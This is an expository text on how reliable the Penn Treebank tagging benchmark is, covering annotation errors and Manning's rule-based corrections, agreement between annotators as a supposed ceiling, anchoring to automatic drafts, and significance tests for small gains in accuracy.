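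Henderson and Brill (2000), in *Bagging and Boosting a Treebank Parser*, did the same for trees. To rule out the parser itself as the cause, they first trained a separate parser on each of the 39,832 training sentences and tested it on that one sentence. They set aside the 4,764 sentences, about 12 per cent, on which this failed, and boosted the parser on the rest. In a run with 5,000 sentences, boosting put most of the weight on fewer than 100. Among the trees with the most weight, they found groups of trees that the parser could learn individually but not together, because annotators had analysed similar constructions in conflicting ways. So the trees have inconsistencies too, which matters because Manning relied on them to correct the tags.

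Each method of finding annotation errors misses some. The simplest is to train a tagger on part of a corpus, tag the rest with it and check every disagreement with the gold standard. This flags many possible errors, but Dickinson and Meurers cite a study of a British corpus in which only 1,296 of 6,326 disagreements turned out to be errors. By 2022, Klie and colleagues had reimplemented 18 methods because researchers had rarely compared them on the same data.

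### Repairing the tags from the trees

Manning wanted corrections that a program could make without a person checking each one. He used the parse trees as evidence because he trusted them more than the tags. A phrase usually has the same category as its main word, so a tree often shows what the tag should have been.

Past participles are a good example. In English, most of them look just like the past tense, and annotators often tagged them as past tense (VBD) when the helping verb was not next to them. Manning suspected that the automatic tagger that made the first draft had got these wrong and that the annotators had let its choice stand, a tendency called anchoring. Suppose the treebank contained this sentence:

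```
(S (NP The company)
   (VP has/VBZ
       (VP raised/VBD
           (NP prices)))
   .)
```

Manning's rule looks for a verb phrase that directly contains a word tagged VBD (past tense). If that phrase sits inside another verb phrase whose own verb is a form of *be*, *have* or *get*, the rule changes the tag to VBN (past participle). In *has raised prices*, the phrase *raised prices* sits inside the one with *has*, so *raised* becomes a participle. The rule also covers *has cut costs and raised prices*, where a phrase joining *cut costs* and *raised prices* comes in between, and *prices raised in May*, where the verb phrase modifies a noun. It leaves a plain past tense, as in *The company raised prices*, unchanged.

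He wrote about 200 such rules, each of which changed between one and several hundred tags. Two of the rules for *that*, which has four possible tags, matched 173 and 285 times.

Some rules only impose a consistent choice and don't correct a mistake. *Airlines* in *United Airlines* is plural in form, but the whole name takes a singular verb, and there are arguments for both the singular and the plural tag. Annotators had chosen the plural tag for such words about three-quarters of the time, so Manning applied it everywhere.

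He wrote the rules while looking at the training text and checked them on the development text, where he narrowed or dropped any that misfired. Then he applied them to the test text without looking at the result. He was confident that at least 98 per cent of the changes there were good ones.

To see what the corrections were worth, he trained his tagger on the original and on the corrected training text, and scored each version against the original and the corrected development text:

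| Training tags | Tags used for scoring | Token accuracy | Sentence accuracy | Wrong tags in 131,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 97.28 | 56.79 | 3,580 |
| corrected | original | 97.21 | 55.87 | 3,680 |
| original | corrected | 97.38 | 57.95 | 3,450 |
| corrected | corrected | 97.75 | 62.66 | 2,960 |

Correcting only the training text lowered the score by 0.07 percentage points, or about 90 words. The development text still contained the old mistakes, and some of these follow patterns. If annotators regularly mistag *that* in a certain construction, a tagger that has learned the mistake will match them, while one that has learned the right tag will be marked wrong each time.

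Correcting only the development text helped a little, since it removed some cases where the tagger was right and the gold label was wrong. Most of the gain came when he corrected both, after which the tagger made 17 per cent fewer errors than at the start.

On the test sections, token accuracy rose from 97.32 to 97.67 per cent, or about 450 more words tagged correctly, and sentence accuracy rose from 56.92 to 61.81 per cent. The 200 rules raised token accuracy by more than all the published progress from Collins's tagger in 2002 to Manning's in 2011, which came to 0.21 of a point. But the two gains are of different kinds, because Manning changed the test as well as the tagger, and any consistent convention is easier to predict than an inconsistent one, whether or not it is correct. As he pointed out, giving each word the same tag everywhere would produce perfect consistency. Accuracy on unknown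 words, whose tags the rules did little to make more regular, fell slightly, from 90.79 to 90.49 per cent.

### How high could a perfect tagger score?

Manning's shares can be used to estimate the noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect tagger could expect given the errors and inconsistencies in the gold standard, though he did not calculate one. His tagger disagreed with the gold standard on 2.72 per cent of the development tokens. Classes 6 and 7 account for 43.5 per cent of these disagreements, or 1.2 points. A perfect tagger would lose about as much, because it would disagree with the wrong labels and match the inconsistent ones only part of the time, so it would score about 98.8 per cent. If it also lost the unclear cases in class 5, it would lose 1.5 points and the ceiling would be 98.5 per cent.

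With a sample of 100 errors, the 95 per cent interval for the combined share of classes 6 and 7 runs from about 34 to 53 per cent, which puts the ceiling between 98.6 and 99.1 per cent. Including class 5 puts it between 98.2 and 98.8 per cent. These ranges account only for sampling error. All 100 errors came from one section, and if annotators differed as much as Ratnaparkhi found, another section could give a different result.

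The sample is also biased in a way that a larger one would not fix, because Manning looked only at words on which the tagger and the gold standard disagreed. When the tagger made the same mistake as an annotator, the word was scored as correct and never reached his sample. A perfect tagger would be marked wrong on those words too, so the real ceiling is lower than 98.8 per cent, and a tagger that copies annotators' mistakes can score above it.

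In 1998 Padró and Màrquez, in *On the Evaluation and Comparison of Taggers*, worked out how far this can distort a score. Let K be the score that a tagger gets, C the share of gold labels that are wrong, u the tagger's chance of giving the true tag where the gold label is wrong, and p the chance that, when it too is wrong there, it makes the same mistake as the annotator. Its real accuracy x is then

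x = K + Cu − C(1 − u)p.

The second term adds back the points the tagger lost where it was right and the annotator was wrong, and the last term subtracts the points it gained by reproducing the annotator's errors. Padró's thesis, *A Hybrid Environment for Syntax-Semantic Tagging*, gives the extreme case, in which a tagger that scores 100 per cent on a test set with 5 per cent wrong tags has a real error rate of 5 per cent.

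Nobody knows u and p, so the formula gives only a range. For a tagger that scores 93 per cent on ambiguous words, with 3 per cent of the gold labels wrong, Padró and Màrquez found that real accuracy could be from 90 to 96 per cent. They then applied more plausible values of u and p to two taggers that scored 91.35 and 92.82 per cent on ambiguous words in the *Journal* text. The ranges still overlapped, and Padró and Màrquez declined to call the second tagger better.

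That is very cautious, because both taggers faced the same wrong labels and the ranking is in doubt only if they treated those labels very differently. When one tagger reproduces a wrong label and the other gives the correct tag, the word is scored wrongly for both, which shifts the gap between them by two words. A gap of 1.47 points would disappear only if the second tagger had reproduced more wrong labels than the first, by about a quarter of all the wrong labels. The gaps between recent taggers are much smaller. A lead of a tenth of a point on the standard test set is 130 words, and it would disappear if the leading tagger had reproduced 65 more wrong labels than the other.

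It is hard to say how often taggers copy the treebank's mistakes. A note in early releases of the treebank put the rate of wrong tags at about 3 per cent. If that is right, a tagger that always gave the true tag would score only 97.0, and Flair's published score of 97.85 must include at least 1,100 copied mistakes on the test set. The 3 per cent figure is rough and may be too high, but the drop in Manning's second experiment shows that copying raises scores.

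Learning the *Journal*'s annotation mistakes helps a tagger only on text with the same mistakes. In *Cross-Domain Evaluation of POS Taggers*, Hansen and van der Goot (2023) took two taggers trained on the *Journal* text and tested them on pages from a video game wiki, which they had labelled themselves according to the Penn manual. They attributed some of the errors to places where the *Journal* annotators had not followed that manual. For instance, *both* should be tagged as a conjunction when it goes with *and*, but it was sometimes tagged as a determiner.

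Parsers learn such habits too. *CAIT* (2026) describes a parser for conversations between children and adults that often labels the possessive in *his coffee* as a determiner. It learned this from its data, where about 3.5 per cent of possessive pronouns have that label, against the usual convention. For phrases such as *grape juice*, the parser had learned the standard relation, compound, but lost points because the gold standard had a different one.

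### Should anyone correct a shared test set?

Manning knew that he was arguing against a strong tradition of leaving data alone, which he thought had started at IBM. One argument for the tradition is that the world is noisy and a program should cope with text and labels as they come. Another is that new results can be compared with old ones if everyone trains and tests on exactly the same files, and correcting the test set prevents this. A third is that if the people who correct the data also build taggers, they may drift towards the labels that their own models predict, which would raise scores without improving tagging.

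Manning accepted that constant data sets have value and that researchers must know about any change, but he thought the field had gone much too far in keeping data constant. Fifteen years after the final version of the *Journal* annotation, many people had noticed mistakes and almost nobody had corrected any. He contrasted this with biology, where scientists rename a plant first identified as an acacia if later evidence shows that it is something else, even when this causes a lot of disruption. He also pointed to the Constraint Grammar tradition, whose linguists had reached up to 99.3 per cent agreement between annotators by writing exhaustive conventions and simplifying some of the choices.

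The disagreement over comparability is smaller than it looks, because researchers can report both scores, as Manning did. The worry about fitting labels to models is more serious. Manning guarded against this mainly by drawing the evidence for most corrections from the trees, which his tagger never saw, and by not looking at the test text. But he found out where to look by running a tagger on the training text. And where neither the trees nor the manual settled a question, he took the annotators' majority choice, which is also the choice a tagger is most likely to make. Some of the 0.35-point gain must therefore come from a test that had become easier to predict rather than from better tagging, though this is no drawback for someone who needs consistent tags.

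The official data changed little. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the treebank, released *English News Text Treebank*, a revision by Bies, Mott and Warner (2015). They brought all 2,312 files into line with newer conventions, including those of OntoNotes, a later corpus that contains much of the same text. They corrected tags only where another change required it, and noted that some known inconsistencies remained.

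### Words with no single right tag

Corrections also have a limit, which Manning illustrates with *worth*. It was once clearly an adjective, but after English lost its case endings it was left with a noun phrase after it, as in *worth ten dollars*. This is normal for a preposition and very rare for an adjective, and grammarians disagree about how to classify the word. The first Penn manual treats it as a preposition in this use. The later manual for the trees mostly treats it as the head of an adjective phrase, and a comment hidden in that manual's file reads, "Sorry, there ain't no 'right' way for these."

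The word *worth* occurs 114 times in the *Journal* text. Some of these are plainly nouns, as in *net worth*. By Manning's account, 73 are not, and annotators tagged 61 of these as adjectives, 10 as prepositions and 2 as nouns. The parse trees don't help decide which tag is right, because eight of the 10 tagged as prepositions are in adjective phrases, and 13 of the 61 tagged as adjectives are in prepositional phrases.

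Manning thinks that *worth* has properties of both classes and is a typical member of neither. Annotators could give a word two tags when they were unsure, but only 147 tokens in the whole corpus have more than one. In nearly all the other doubtful cases, an annotator either chose arbitrarily or accepted the draft tagger's choice. Manning's practical answer was to settle such words by convention, since few applications depend on the choice, and to admit that the convention is not evidence of what the word really is.

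In *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?* (2014), Plank, Hovy and Søgaard set out to measure how common such cases are by having people with linguistics degrees tag newspaper text, Twitter posts and transcripts of speech, using 12 broad tags and no manual. The annotators disagreed about the same things in all three, such as whether *out* in *goes out* is a preposition or a particle. Random slips would not produce such a regular pattern.

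They then used a version of Dickinson and Meurers's method on section 00 of the *Journal* text to collect words with conflicting tags, and asked three people with doctorates in linguistics whether each tag was plausible in its context. Only about 20 per cent of the conflicts were real errors. In the others, both tags were plausible. They also showed ten of the examples to nine members of a linguistics faculty, who disagreed on eight of them.

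This seems to contradict Dickinson and Meurers, who had judged 98 per cent of their variations to be errors, but the two studies asked different questions. Dickinson and Meurers asked whether identical contexts could justify different tags, which they almost never can, while Plank and colleagues asked whether each tag was defensible by itself, and it usually was. Their tags were also too broad to show some of the clearest mistakes, such as a participle with a past tense tag. Manning's sample is consistent with their finding. Of the errors he put in classes 5 to 7, only 28 per cent occurred because the gold label was simply wrong.

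Plank and colleagues concluded that projects should keep such disagreements and set fewer conventions, because a manual that forces agreement builds one theory of grammar into the data. Manning wanted more conventions, though he also thought that many of the choices were arbitrary. The standard test counts a tag as an error if it differs from the annotators' choice, even when both are defensible.

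Researchers have since found the same mixture of error and legitimate disagreement in tasks where the labels depend much more on opinion. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two collections of human preferences between AI answers, in which people disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. To tell the two apart, *VariErr NLI* (2024) has annotators give a reason for each label. The Penn annotators did not record their reasons, so for most of the doubtful tags in the *Journal* text nobody can tell a deliberate choice from a mistake.

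## 1993 to 2016: agreement between human annotators as a ceiling

If trained linguists can't agree on the tag of a word such as *worth*, no tagger can match all of them. The rate at which people agree can therefore look like the highest score a tagger could reach. According to Manning, computational linguists, at least in the United States, commonly believed that this rate was 97 per cent for tagging. By that standard, taggers had been better than people since Collins's tagger in 2002.

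### Where the 97 per cent came from

Manning traced the number to a note in early releases of the treebank that estimated a tagging error rate of about 3 per cent. Marcus and colleagues had published the same estimate in 1993. But this error rate does not determine how often annotators agree. Two annotators who each mistag 3 per cent of words disagree on nearly 6 per cent if they never make the same mistake, and on none if they always do, so their agreement could be from 94 to 100 per cent.

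Marcus and colleagues also thought people could do better than 3 per cent. In two small parts of the corpus, about 184,000 tokens in total, a second annotator rechecked the tags and the project then resolved the differences. They estimated the remaining error there at well under 1 per cent. They planned to reduce the error in the whole corpus to about 1 per cent by retraining the draft tagger on it and adjudicating between the new output and the existing tags. According to Manning, this work was never done. The Penn Treebank Project's index to its second release dates the *Journal* tags to the winter and spring of 1990. The only later changes it lists are technical repairs and a few corrected tags.

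### Tagging by hand and correcting a draft

The project had measured agreement in an experiment at its start, to decide whether annotators should tag text by hand or correct a program's draft. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz used four annotators with graduate training in linguistics and eight 2,000-word samples from the Brown Corpus. Each annotator tagged four samples by hand and then corrected drafts of the other four. The benchmark in the last row is the Brown Corpus's own tags, which the project converted to the Penn tagset and carefully corrected.

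| | Tagging by hand | Correcting a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 | 20 |
| Words on which two annotators disagreed (%) | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| Words tagged differently from the benchmark (%) | 5.4 | 4.0 |

One sample contained many placeholders for chemical formulas, for which the annotators had no rule. Excluding that sample lowers disagreement in the correcting task to 3.5 per cent and error to 3.4 per cent. Correcting was faster, more consistent and apparently more accurate, so the project adopted it, and later treebanks of German, French and Arabic did the same.

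The speed result is solid, but the accuracy result is weaker than it looks. The annotators always did the correcting second, when they had more practice. The tagger that produced the drafts was also trained on the Brown Corpus, the source of both the samples and the benchmark tags, so a draft tag that an annotator accepted was more likely to match the benchmark than it would have been on new text.

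Combining the two error measures gives an estimate of how often annotators made the same mistake. Two annotators who each departed from the benchmark on 5.4 per cent of words would have disagreed on about 10.8 per cent if they had never made the same mistake. They disagreed on 7.2 per cent, so both gave the same wrong tag on roughly 1.8 per cent of words. The same calculation for correcting gives about 1.95 per cent. Both estimates assume that two annotators who got the same word wrong chose the same wrong tag. Correcting a draft thus reduced the mistakes that annotators made separately, from about 3.6 to 2 per cent of words, but not the ones they shared.

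### Does the draft pull annotators towards it?

Some tags in the *Journal* text look like uncorrected errors from the automatic draft. In section 02, Manning found *newsweekly* tagged as an adverb in *the largest newsweekly*. A program that guesses tags from word endings could easily make this mistake because the word ends in *-ly*, but a linguist tagging by hand would be very unlikely to.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured the strength of this anchoring in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. Five students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology annotated 360 sentences (6,979 tokens) from exam essays by learners of English. All five were majoring or minoring in linguistics and had trained for two months, then annotated a treebank for five months. For each sentence, four randomly chosen students produced three gold standards. One student annotated the sentence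 from scratch and another reviewed the result. A third reviewed the output of the Turbo tagger and parser, and a fourth reviewed the output of the Stanford tagger and the RBG parser.

The reviewers did not know whether they were looking at a person's work or a program's. They also had to approve or change every label explicitly, which should have discouraged them from waving labels through. Berzak and colleagues then scored both systems against all three standards:

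| System | Measure | Standard made by people | Standard made from its own output | Standard made from the other system's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | tags | 95.32 | 97.62 | 96.43 |
| | UAS | 87.29 | 91.86 | 88.65 |
| | LAS | 82.29 | 89.16 | 84.42 |
| Stanford and RBG | tags | 95.59 | 97.76 | 96.64 |
| | UAS | 87.19 | 91.22 | 89.16 |
| | LAS | 82.05 | 87.87 | 84.86 |

On the human-made standard, the two systems differed by 0.1 points in UAS. On a standard made by correcting one system's output, that system led by about 2.6 points, so the choice of which output to correct could decide the ranking. Both systems also scored higher on a standard made from the other's output than on the human-made one, because parsers make some of the same choices and reviewers leave them unchanged. On average, systems made about half as many tagging errors and about a third fewer attachment errors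 when scored against a standard made from their own output instead of the human-made one.

A higher score on a corrected draft does not prove bias, since the program may have been right where the person working from scratch made a mistake. So the fifth student ranked the alternatives wherever the standards differed, without knowing which version was which. The judges preferred the human tag to the one from the Turbo draft in 64 per cent of 199 cases, and the human choice of head word in 64 per cent of 444. Against the other system's draft, they preferred the human tag in 57 per cent of cases, which was not statistically significant, and the human head in 61 per cent. The judges preferred the human standard overall, but they chose the corrected draft in more than a third of cases, so the programs' higher scores were partly justified.

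The harm came mostly from choices that only one program had made. Where a reviewer had approved a tag that the other program had not chosen, the judges preferred the human tag in 74 to 85 per cent of cases. Where both programs agreed on a label that differed from the human standard, the judges split almost evenly on tags, preferring the human one in 52 per cent of cases. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggested that people review only the labels on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch.

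A later experiment on Czech found no loss of quality from correcting parser output. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) had four annotators draw dependency trees for a Czech translation of *Journal* text, half from scratch and half by correcting a parser. With no other help, the annotators reached a UAS of 96.5 either way. The parser was much better than the ones in the learner English experiment, with a UAS of about 93 on this kind of text against 87, so annotators had fewer mistakes to miss. With such a small sample, a true difference of a point could have gone unnoticed. The experiment also did not compare different parsers' scores on the resulting trees, where Berzak and colleagues found the largest effect.

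### Agreement on the *Journal* text

Two annotators who start from the same draft may agree because of it, so Berzak and colleagues measured agreement without a shared draft. They took 300 sentences (7,227 tokens) from section 23, the standard parsing test set. Two students annotated each sentence from scratch, and two others each reviewed one of the annotations, which removed slips but kept the two versions independent.

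| | Tags | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotations from scratch | 94.78 | 93.07 | 88.32 |
| The same after separate reviews | 95.65 | 94.17 | 90.33 |

They compared these rates with published scores of 97.24 for the 2003 Stanford tagger (97.21 in Manning's list) and 94.61 UAS for a 2016 parser, the best they cited. They concluded that taggers had passed human agreement and parsers had reached it.

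Neither comparison is exact. Berzak and colleagues left punctuation out of their agreement rates, while the standard tagging score includes it. If about one token in eight is punctuation and the tagger gets all of it right, its accuracy on words alone is about 96.9 per cent, which reduces its lead from 1.6 points to 1.2. In parsing, the students followed different dependency conventions from those used for the published scores. The agreement rate of 94.17 comes from only 300 sentences and is uncertain by at least half a point either way, so the parser's lead of 0.44 means little.

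Other estimates put people well ahead of parsers. Google's *Announcing SyntaxNet* (2016) reported a parser that found over 94 per cent of the dependencies in the Penn Treebank test, while linguists trained for the task agreed in 96 to 97 per cent of cases in the company's own annotation projects. The second figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the annotators started from the same draft. Reviewers seem to be influenced as much by a person's draft as by a program's. In the learner English experiment, students who reviewed another student's annotation agreed with it at a UAS of 97.16, about three points above the agreement between independent annotators on the easier *Journal* text.

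### How a program can beat the agreement rate

A program can match people more often than they match each other without knowing anything they don't. Manning found that annotators gave *Airlines* in names such as *United Airlines* the plural tag about three-quarters of the time. Two annotators who each choose the plural tag with a probability of 0.75 agree with a probability of 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 per cent. A tagger that has seen many such names learns to choose the plural every time, and matches either annotator 75 per cent of the time. In general, if annotators choose the commoner of two tags with probability p, the tagger's advantage is

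p − (p² + (1 − p)²) = (2p − 1)(1 − p).

The advantage is largest, at 12.5 points, when p is 0.75. It disappears when annotators always agree or are evenly split, as they nearly were on *the '30s*.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to test whether agreement between annotators limits a model's score, in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators gave each item one of two labels at random, with probabilities that depended on a number attached to the item. A simple model learned from 1,000 items, half labelled by each annotator. On new items, the annotators agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.58 (calculated here on labels, not phrases), and the model agreed with them at 0.67. The model did better because it always chose the more likely label, while the annotators sometimes chose the other one. It could still do better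 when the annotators had somewhat different standards, but not when it lacked too much of the information they used. Agreement did predict the model's score, with a correlation of 0.48 across simulations, which may be why people treat it as a limit.

A tagger's second advantage is that it scores higher by copying the treebank's tagging habits, including the draft tagger's choices that the annotators left unchanged. The students in the agreement experiment never saw a draft. On learner English, a tagger gained about 1.1 points from a gold standard built on another program's output, nearly all of the Stanford tagger's 1.2-point lead over the students. The gain on the *Journal* text may be larger or smaller, but the way the annotators made the gold standard could account for a lead of this size.

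*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that a program's accuracy against the combined labels of several people can be a lower bound on its accuracy against the truth. This suggests that scores on human labels understate real accuracy. The bound can't be relied on for the *Journal* tags, because they are not combined labels and taggers copy some of the treebank's mistakes.

### Agreement can be raised

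Berzak and colleagues expected more training, better guidelines and automatic checks to raise their agreement rates, which they did not present as an upper limit. The best evidence that such rates can be raised comes from Constraint Grammar, a parsing approach in which linguists write rules to eliminate impossible analyses.

Voutilainen and Järvinen (1995), in *Specifying a shallow grammatical representation for parsing purposes*, annotated 6,071 words themselves, taken from a software manual, a scientific magazine and a newspaper. A program listed the possible analyses of each word, and the two researchers separately marked the right one. Before any discussion, they agreed on 99.1 to 99.3 per cent of words, depending on the text. Most of the differences were slips of attention. After discussion they agreed on every word, and accepted two analyses for only three words.

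Voutilainen (1999), in *An experiment on the upper bound of interjudge agreement*, repeated the test with two newcomers, because two experts who know a tagset intimately are not typical annotators. The newcomers had about 30 hours of training and tagged 55,724 words from four texts, including patents and Californian law. Their first versions differed on 513 words, or 0.9 per cent. Working alone, each then rechecked those words, which were mixed with other words so that neither could defer to the other. This reduced the differences to 112 words. After almost nine hours of negotiation, they still disagreed on 13 words and were both unsure about 14.

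These rates are not directly comparable with the Penn ones. In the 1995 test, 59 per cent of the words had only one possible analysis in the program's list, so the list settled them. On the other 41 per cent, the two experts still disagreed only about 2 per cent of the time. The tagset has about 180 combinations of tags, many more than Penn's 48, but it leaves out distinctions that sentence structure cannot settle. It tags every *-ing* form before a noun as an adjective, for example, and does not separate nouns from adjectives when the two have much the same meaning. Penn annotators had to decide such cases, which are among those Manning found unclear or inconsistent. Some of the higher agreement therefore comes from leaving out hard distinctions, and some from a detailed manual and a second look. Penn could have added a second look, as it did for the texts it corrected twice.

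### What "human level" means here

If each word has only one correct tag, at least one annotator is wrong whenever two disagree, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. The students disagreed on 4.35 per cent of tags after review, so on average they were at most about 97.8 per cent accurate. This limit applies only to the annotators, not to a program. The Stanford tagger's accuracy of 97.24 per cent is below the limit, so the experiment doesn't show whether the students were more or less accurate than the tagger.

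Settling that would require people to tag the test sections by the Penn manual, with both their tags and the taggers' scored against labels adjudicated by several experts. The published comparison supports only the narrower claim that taggers match the treebank's labels more often than two well-trained students, tagging from scratch, matched each other. It does not follow that taggers understand grammar better. Manning observed that taggers still regularly make egregious errors, while much of the disagreement between people comes from inattention or missing conventions.

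A benchmark can still have something left to measure after scores pass the agreement rate. Today's best taggers, at about 97.7 per cent, are about two points above the students' agreement rate. The noise ceiling of 98.5 to 98.8 per cent is probably a little too high, but it leaves room for a better tagger to get several hundred more words in the test set right, and perhaps as many as 1,400.

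## 2012 to 2020: testing whether a small gap on one test set is real

The best taggers may still be able to tag several hundred more test words correctly, so a new tagger's lead of a hundred words may be real progress. The lead may also be due to chance, because sections 22 to 24 are a small sample of one newspaper's text, and the older tagger might score higher on another sample of the same size.

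### The error in a single score

Statisticians measure this luck by treating the test set as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same approach for tests of language models. Researchers want to know a tagger's accuracy on the whole supply, and its test score is only an estimate of that. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value. For a tagger that gets a share p of n independent tokens right, it is

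SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 97 per cent accuracy on 129,654 tokens, the standard error is 0.047 of a percentage point. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 0.09 of a point, or 120 tokens. About 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way from different samples would contain the true accuracy.

Gorman and Bedrick retrained six taggers on the standard split and calculated an interval for each:

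| Tagger | Published accuracy | Accuracy after retraining | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT | 96.46 | 96.46 | 96.36–96.56 |
| Collins | 97.11 | 97.14 | 97.04–97.23 |
| LAPOS | 97.22 | 97.22 | 97.13–97.31 |
| Stanford | 97.32 | 97.35 | 97.26–97.44 |
| NLP4J | 97.64 | 97.42 | 97.33–97.50 |
| Flair | 97.85 | 97.74 | 97.65–97.82 |

The four middle taggers' intervals overlap with their neighbours', but the gaps aren't necessarily due to chance. The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is less than the sum of their standard errors. For LAPOS and Stanford, the standard error of the gap is 0.064, so their gap of 0.13 is 2.04 standard errors, just over the usual threshold of 1.96. The gap of 0.07 between Stanford and NLP4J is only 1.1 standard errors.

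### Comparing two taggers word by word

Two taggers' scores on the same text are not independent, because many of the same words are hard for both. An easy sample raises both scores and hardly changes the gap. A paired test compares the systems item by item, so it can detect smaller gaps than an unpaired test can.

The usual paired test for accuracy is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores every token that both taggers get right or both get wrong, since these don't affect the gap. Let a be the number of tokens that only the first tagger gets right, b the number that only the second gets right, and n = a + b. If the taggers are equally accurate, each of these n disputed tokens is like the toss of a fair coin. The number a then has a mean of n/2 and a variance of n/4. The gap a − b equals 2a − n, so it has a mean of zero and a variance of n. Dividing the gap by its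 standard deviation gives

z = (a − b)/√(a + b).

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the taggers are really equally good. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 gives a p-value below 0.05, which researchers conventionally call significant.

The gap of 0.13 percentage points between LAPOS and Stanford is about 169 tokens. If, for example, exactly one of the two taggers is right on 2,000 tokens, Stanford on 1,085 of them and LAPOS on 915, then z is 170/√2000, or 3.8, and a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 7,000 times. The unpaired calculation gave a z of only 2.04.

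The fewer tokens the taggers dispute, the smaller the gap that counts as significant:

| Disputed tokens | Smallest significant gap (tokens) | In points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 62 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 88 | 0.07 |
| 4,000 | 124 | 0.10 |
| 6,850 | 162 | 0.13 |

The last row shows roughly how many tokens would be disputed between LAPOS and Stanford if their errors were unrelated. The figure of 2,000 is an assumption, but Gorman and Bedrick's results suggest that it is about right. They ran McNemar's test on every pair of the six taggers and found every gap significant, even the one of about 91 tokens between Stanford and NLP4J. That gap can be significant only if the pair has no more than about 2,200 disputed tokens, or 2,800 if the gap is as large as the rounded scores allow. Manning's last improvement to his own tagger raised its score by 0.03 of a point, or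 39 tokens, which would be significant only if there were fewer than 400 disputed tokens between the two versions.

McNemar's test assumes that the disputed tokens are independent, but they are not. One wrong tag can cause a tagger to get the next word wrong, and a tagger that mistags a company's name may repeat the error throughout an article. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* that many sentences in the treebank also share an article, a writer or an editor. The test set therefore contains less independent evidence than its token count suggests, and the simple formulas underestimate the standard error.

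A clustered standard error corrects for this by adding a term for every pair of items in the same group. These terms are large when items in a group tend to be right or wrong together. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller calculated a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 without clustering. Tagging errors cluster much less within sentences, with about 1.5 errors in each sentence that has any, but they may also cluster within articles. If clustering doubled the standard error, z in the example would fall from 3.8 to 1.9 and the gap would no longer be significant.

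### The bootstrap for F1

McNemar's test needs items that are simply right or wrong. F1 is not an average over such items, because EVALB pools the phrases of all sentences, so the effect of one sentence on the score depends on the others. Parsing researchers therefore often use the paired bootstrap, which simulates new test sets by resampling the one they have:

1. For each sentence, record the number of gold phrases and, for each parser, the number of phrases it proposed and the number it got right.
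2. Draw as many sentences as section 23 contains, at random and with replacement, so that some occur several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate both parsers' F1 on this sample and record the gap.
4. Repeat this at least 10,000 times.
5. Take as the p-value the share of samples in which the gap is more than twice the gap on the real test set.

The last step doubles the observed gap because the samples come from a test set on which one parser leads. If that lead is 0.3 points, the gaps in the samples scatter around 0.3, whereas gaps between equally good parsers would scatter around zero. A chance lead of 0.3 therefore corresponds to a gap of 0.6 in the samples. If 200 of 10,000 samples have a gap above 0.6, the p-value is 0.02.

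Resampling whole sentences keeps each sentence's phrases together, which matters because a single wrong attachment can make several phrases wrong. Researchers can resample whole articles to account for links between sentences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to a set of paraphrased questions by resampling each question with all its paraphrases.

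Another test, approximate randomisation, repeatedly swaps the two systems' outputs on a random subset of sentences and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT* (Riezler and Maxwell, 2005) found that, in machine translation experiments, approximate randomisation gave more conservative p-values than the bootstrap, which was more likely to produce false positives.

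### How large a gain usually has to be

Researchers used to rely on rules of thumb, such as treating a gain of 0.4 in F1 as significant in parsing. Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, tested such rules on many pairs of systems. Some pairs came from public competitions, including one with 21 dependency parsers. For constituency parsing, they made their own pairs by retraining parsers on random resamples of the training set. They ran a bootstrap on each pair and, among the pairs with p-values close to 0.05, found the gain that 95 per cent fell below. On section 23 this was 0.47 points of F1 for closely related parsers and 0.57 for unrelated ones, or about 210 and 250 phrases. The outputs of related parsers differ on fewer phrases, so a smaller gain is enough for significance.

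Brendan O'Connor objected in *p-values, CDF's, NLP etc* (2012) that no fixed gain can imply significance, because the p-value depends on the size of the test set and on how much the two systems' results vary. Berg-Kirkpatrick replied that near a p-value of 0.05 the size of the test set matters much more than the choice of systems, so a threshold for one test set is roughly right. Both points hold, so a threshold helps readers of old papers that give only scores, but it can't replace a test on the systems' outputs.

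The two thresholds also go out of date as parsers improve. The parsers in the 2012 experiments made many more errors than today's, with errors falling from about 10 per cent of phrases to about 4. If the number of disputed phrases has fallen in proportion, the thresholds shrink to roughly 0.3 and 0.36. The record for a single parser is only 0.14 above the previous best, and most gaps between the leading parsers since 2019 are probably too small to be significant on section 23.

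Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues also checked whether a significant winner keeps its lead on other text. They first treated the 24,000 sentences of the Brown Corpus as if they were all of English, so that they knew which parser of each pair was really better, and drew test sets of 1,600 sentences from it. When the p-value was close to 0.05, the bootstrap picked the better parser in 92 per cent of cases. They then took winners on section 23 and checked how often they also won elsewhere:

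| p-value on section 23 | Also ahead on section 22 (%) | On section 24 (%) | On the Brown Corpus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00125–0.0025 | 97 | 95 | 73 |
| 0.01–0.02 | 88 | 92 | 54 |
| 0.04–0.08 | 83 | 74 | 48 |

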